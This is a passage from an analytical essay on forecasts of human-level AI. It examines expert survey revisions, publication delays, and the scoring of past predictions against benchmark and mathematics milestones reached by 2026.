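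More than four-fifths of the rise that experts had expected by December had therefore happened by early May. People who answered in the survey's last three days could have known this, but most of the panel had already answered. Comparing early and late answers could help show how much one result changes people's minds, though people who answer late may differ in other ways too.

### Revisions that keep going the same way

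A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2040 but expects to say 40% next year. They already believe that the evidence justifies 40%, so they should say 40% now. In symbols, if $p_t$ is today's probability and $p_{t+1}$ next year's,

$$p_t = E[p_{t+1}]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything that might happen in between. The forecast can still change a great deal. Someone at 30% might think it equally likely that next year's news will take them to 45% or to 15%, and these average out to 30%.

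Over many survey rounds, good forecasters should revise their estimates in both directions. If nearly all the revisions go in the same direction, the forecasters probably reacted too little each time, and each revision includes evidence they should have used earlier. Anchoring on a previous answer or a published date would have this effect.

ESPAI's history fits this description, but weakly. The HLMI date moved one year earlier in 2022 and 13 years earlier in 2023, and the 2024 report's title suggests another move in the same direction. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. The evidence is a little stronger than that, because every year without HLMI should push the date slightly later, as with the shift from 2061 to 2064, unless there is good news. The FAOL date doesn't fit, because it moved later before it moved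 earlier.

Forecast dates can also move earlier in survey after survey even if experts respond correctly to new evidence. Companies may have increased their AI spending several times in ways nobody could have foreseen, with each increase justifying a new revision. However, evidence about short-range forecasts makes under-reaction more plausible. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts and superforecasters had both expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

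The rule applies to one person's beliefs over time, so a survey with a new sample each round can't test it properly. LEAP could, once it has asked the same question three times. Analysts would check whether members who raised their forecasts between the first two rounds tended to raise them again before the third. Random noise would produce the opposite pattern, because an answer that is too high by accident usually falls next time. So if members kept moving in the same direction, that would be good evidence that they had been updating too slowly.

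If researchers do react too little, moving the latest HLMI date several years earlier to correct for it would still be risky, because there have been so few survey rounds. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and anyone who extrapolated that trend in 2022 would have adjusted their forecast in the wrong direction.

### The cost of publishing late

A survey can only inform people about changing beliefs if they see the results before beliefs change again. The delay before results are released has ranged from a day to more than two years.

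| Survey | Fieldwork | First published results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2019 to March 2020 | June 2022 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | August 2022 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | 2026 |
| LEAP, eighth round | April to May 2026 | June 2026 |

Zhang's paper is dated 10 June 2022, but its forecast of 2060 reflects opinions from before GPT-3, which was already two years old, so it was not a current forecast. AI Impacts began its next survey two days later and also got 2060.

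The 2024 ESPAI round had a more serious delay. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for results from 2024 or 2025, because the existing surveys were "now a few years old". Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. At the end of October, AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon", and its blog had not announced them by early January 2026. By then the answers were at least a year old and predated the AI systems of 2025.

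In the meantime, people kept using the older figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still uses the 2047 date from October 2023 to show what AI researchers expect, though the opinions behind it were by then two and a half years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results as a preprint within three months, but the journal version appeared in October 2025, so a reader who sees only the journal's date could mistake the results for new.

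A delay matters more when opinion is changing quickly. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast HLMI date in results several years old would have been out by a year at most. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved by almost a year every month, so year-old results would have been about a decade out. Readers can't tell how fast opinion is changing until someone publishes a newer survey.

Small teams can react much faster. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months later, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone on the team thought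 AI would likely reach the milestone in 2027. They warned that the post might contain errors because they had written it quickly. Forecasts from a few people who already share an outlook also don't show what the wider field believes.

Large surveys could avoid much of the delay by publishing a rough figure first. AI Impacts did this in 2022, when Grace posted a preliminary HLMI date of 2059 one day after the survey closed. The final analysis changed it by one year.

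## How survey forecasts have compared with events

Most survey forecasts of human-level AI are for dates decades away, so nobody can score them yet. Researchers have instead scored public predictions from earlier decades and survey forecasts of milestones narrower than HLMI.

### Public predictions since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts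 and from past failures.

They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which doesn't fit the theory.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the finding about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column that had been taken to identify experts actually recorded how each person had reached their prediction. The 62 "expert" entries were those that relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

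Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field, and this time the groups differed. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away. The share was 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The data were sparse, but they don't support the claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates people predict.

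Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but maintained that experts predict AI badly, because they disagree widely and many of their past predictions have failed. AI Impacts notes that wide disagreement shows that many individual predictions are wrong, but not that the whole set is uninformative. The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, so the failures came from people who expected AI fairly soon. RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still quotes the original finding without mentioning the error.

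Public predictions are also a poor guide to surveys, because the people who publish dates choose to do so. Armstrong entered each survey as one prediction, its median respondent's, so a survey of 67 computer scientists counts as much as one journalist's prediction. Michie's 1972 survey is the only major one whose median date, about 2022, has passed. Few people would say that a computer with adult human-level intelligence existed by then, but respondents expect a median date to pass without the event half the time.

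### Scoring the 2016 milestones

ESPAI's milestones offer a better test because there are many of them and some were forecast for early dates. Levermore (2023) checked 32 tasks from the 2016 round against what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. Because a task counts as feasible in ESPAI up to a year before a lab achieves it, he scored the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

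| Chance given by the median respondent | Tasks | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated that respondents expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and he judged that ten were. These results are close to what well-calibrated forecasters would get.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The score would have been 0.27 if respondents had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts to different tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first.

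Their skill was modest, however. Suppose someone had known that ten of the 32 tasks would be met but not which ones, and had given each a chance of 10/32. Their score would have been

$$\frac{10}{32}\times\frac{22}{32} \approx 0.215$$

Respondents did about as well without knowing the total, which is respectable. But their knowledge of individual tasks added little beyond a good guess at the overall pace of progress.

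Some of Levermore's verdicts are debatable. He judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks, although ChatGPT was already available. He explains in the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, that he also left out GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month.

### Ten milestones with the evidence up to 2026

The next table combines Levermore's verdicts with evidence from after February 2023, taken from Todd and the research group Epoch AI. The dates from the 2016 survey are median answers in the fixed-probabilities format.

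| Milestone | Survey and date for a 50% chance | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016: 2019 | Met by February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 2016: 2020 | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2016: about 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
| Handle telephone banking as well as people | 2016: 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
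| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2016: 2026 | Met by February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
| Write simple Python code | 2016: 2026; 2022: 2027 | Met by February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2023: 2028 or earlier | Probably met by the end of 2025 | AI passed the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016: 2051 | Met by 2026 | AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems |
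| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2016: 2066 | Met by October 2026, except perhaps for choosing the theorems | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems |
| Solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank | 2024: about 2054 | Probably met in September 2026 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |

Respondents' dates were too early for games, laundry and telephone calls, and too late for code and mathematics. In 2023 Levermore wrote that text generation and coding had advanced faster than respondents expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. One possible explanation is that people judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for a person. In 2016 respondents gave their latest dates to publishable theorems, the Putnam competition and a bestselling novel, which are beyond most people. They gave an earlier date to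 folding laundry, which almost anyone can do.

The Python forecast was wrong partly because respondents underestimated what AI could already do. In the summer 2022 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write such code by about 2027, but Levermore judged that it could do so by February 2023. The task therefore already met ESPAI's definition of feasible when they answered. Many of those who happened to get this question may not have followed progress in code generation.

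The 2016 forecasts would probably score worse now than they did when Levermore scored them. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031 and a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2026. AI has matched the best Putnam entrants well before 2031 and has met most of the theorem milestone by 2026.

### The mathematics forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of this rank, and their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, although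 formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after the survey, compared with the nearly 30 years implied by the median answer.

Other forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress, though later forecasts tended to be closer. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd, a member of the panel, gave AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" on isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

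By June 2026, the median forecast on another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), was December 2035. The question had only 17 forecasters and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which delays the date. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, a forecast that did not depend on journal publication. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

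In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of something nobody could forecast. They distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will solve a famous problem, and the two thought any such forecast would need very wide error bars. AI researchers had even less basis for a forecast, since they had to judge both how hard the problem was and how AI's mathematical ability would grow.

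Todd says he was wrong because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024, when AI had made few original discoveries in mathematics. If many ESPAI respondents shared it, averaging their answers could not have removed the resulting error.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Comparing different groups' answers to the same questions helps separate errors that come from AI expertise, or the lack of it, from errors that nearly everyone makes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. According to RAND's review, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of discussion.

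The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's near-term forecasts. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars did not carry over to these questions.

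LEAP's members made a similar error three years later. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The size of the surprise is uncertain because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. But the median forecast was equivalent to about two problems, so it was too low even allowing for some luck.

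A group that expected HLMI much sooner than ESPAI's respondents did better at forecasting. In a survey that opened in late 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress for the end of 2025. The organisers recruited most of them through social media and the newsletter of AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030, whereas ESPAI's respondents had given it a 50% chance by 2047.

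| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
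| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecast mostly right on benchmarks. It was almost exact for two benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which helped many of the forecasters. The model's announced scores raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard had answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

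Even so, LEAP members generally expected slower progress on FrontierMath than the AI Digest forecasters did. In August 2025, Todd forecast in the LEAP survey that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. More than six months earlier, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey had been 40% by the end of 2025. The groups differed in many ways, so we can't tell whether the AI Digest forecasters did better because they followed AI more closely, already expected fast progress, or were lucky.

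Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their survey included an outdated baseline, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical high forecast to only about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share.

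### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts and ranked the groups that had made them. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most and that experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months to come true would have done well.

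The original sources support Todd's main conclusion that forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but some details differ. Todd writes that most LEAP members expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. But METR published that result on 8 May, and it exceeded the public's median forecast but not those of experts or superforecasters. Experts also don't always expect faster progress than superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

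Todd gives a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% around the same time. If the test still had 15 problems, those scores mean eight and five problems solved, respectively. Both scores are well above the experts' forecast for 2026.

How accurate company leaders' predictions appear depends on how they are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include claims that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. A prediction that comes true a year late is a failure by this method but only slightly too optimistic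 by Todd's, so the two results are compatible. The ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

Some bold forecasts have held up fairly well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI research becoming automated within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and different ways of averaging gave between 58% and 84%. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

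Forecasters generally didn't underestimate AI's effect on the wider economy. Todd notes that most expected no large changes in economic output or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. Their errors were mostly about what AI systems can do and how much companies earn from them.

### Markets, models and trends

RAND's review compares surveys with prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation as ways to forecast advanced AI.

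Prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus reward accuracy, and users can update their forecasts as news arrives. Metaculus has a good record on short-range questions. On long-range questions, traders may have to tie up their money for decades. The sites also need a definition of artificial general intelligence that someone can check, which tends to make the target easier than HLMI. In early 2026, the Metaculus median was about 2033, much earlier than ESPAI's 2047, but some of the gap must come from the easier target and the later date of the forecast.

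Models based on computing power state their assumptions, so readers can see why a forecast changes, which is hard with a survey. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model, which starts from the computation a brain-like system would need, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Similar calculations with newer data on hardware and algorithms give about 2030. But these calculations rely on estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by orders of magnitude.

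All these methods have moved towards earlier dates. They are only partly independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than RAND's review suggests by treating them as independent. Survey respondents read about the models, modellers use the same benchmark results as the markets, and everyone saw ChatGPT. None of the methods has a record of successfully forecasting human-level AI, so their agreement doesn't show that the earlier dates are right.

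Trends in benchmark scores can be scored sooner, and they turn out to give much the same answers as experts. RAND's review says that the length of task AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from its value of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, by the end of the year it would reach

$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

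The median LEAP expert predicted exactly this number. Whether or not experts used this calculation, the survey on this question added no information beyond a well-known trend.

Extrapolation also requires choices, such as where to start measuring growth. Benchmark scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near 100%, so analysts often convert a score $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, and assume that the odds grow by a constant factor each year. On FrontierMath, the score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so the odds were 0.69. Two starting points for measuring that year's growth were defensible. Measured from the 2% record before o3, the odds had multiplied by about 34 during the year, and the same growth rate for nine more months would give a score of 91%. Measured from o3's 24%, they had roughly doubled, which would give 55%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%.

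In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Miles Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions about AI progress. He found that he had done best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a vague sense that a subject was popular. His overall Brier score was 0.22, about the same as ESPAI's respondents got on the 2016 milestones, though the questions were different.

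Alexander calls AI an anomaly among forecasting subjects, because methods that work elsewhere have underestimated it every year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. One reason for doubt is that the misses are not independent. A single strong model can raise the scores for mathematics, programming and computer use together. If $n$ questions have errors with correlation $r$, they contain roughly as much information as

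$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten misses count for less than two. Forecasters have been too slow on AI benchmarks in several different years, however, so one lucky model can't explain the whole record.

### What a missed median shows

If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the forecast of 2054 for solving a Millennium problem was 28 years too late. How wrong the respondents were also depends on how much probability they gave to the first two years.

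Two people can both put the 50% date 30 years away and still disagree widely about the chance of success within two years. Under the gamma curves that ESPAI uses, that chance is 0.6% for a person whose curve has a shape of 2, and 14% for a person whose curve is much more spread out, with a shape of 0.5. An early success should badly damage our trust in the first person's forecast, but would only mildly surprise the second person. To score ESPAI properly, AI Impacts would need to report how much probability its combined curve gave to success by the end of 2026.

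A few surprises are also normal. If researchers give each of 39 milestones a 5% chance of arriving within two years, and those chances are right, about two should arrive. Looking only at those two would make good forecasts seem bad. The mathematics forecast is partly an example of this selection, because people noticed it after it had failed. But the Putnam and theorem forecasts erred in the same direction, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation.

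Early results can change how much we trust different forecasters without proving anyone wrong. If one forecaster gave an event a 5% chance and another gave it 50%, and the event happens, the second forecaster's credibility relative to the first rises tenfold. Whether this should carry over to their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on how closely the event is connected with HLMI.

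The connection may be loose. HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task, so if $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ are the dates for the individual tasks,

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max(T_1, \ldots, T_n)$$

Machines could reach the mathematics milestone 28 years early without changing the HLMI date if they still take until 2047 to install electrical wiring in a house, another ESPAI milestone. Researchers' errors on laundry and telephone calls would, if anything, suggest a later HLMI date. But if AI that is good at mathematics and programming also speeds up research on robots, the slowest tasks would arrive sooner too.

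In the AI Digest survey, near-term accuracy was little help in judging whose HLMI forecast is more likely to be right. The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which the AI Futures Project says would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on course for that year. But people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean for real work.

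The absence of HLMI so far is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are, because ESPAI's 2016 and 2023 curves both gave it only about a 10% chance or less of arriving by now. People who expected HLMI in 2030 and people who expected it in 2100 would mostly have agreed that it wouldn't be here yet.
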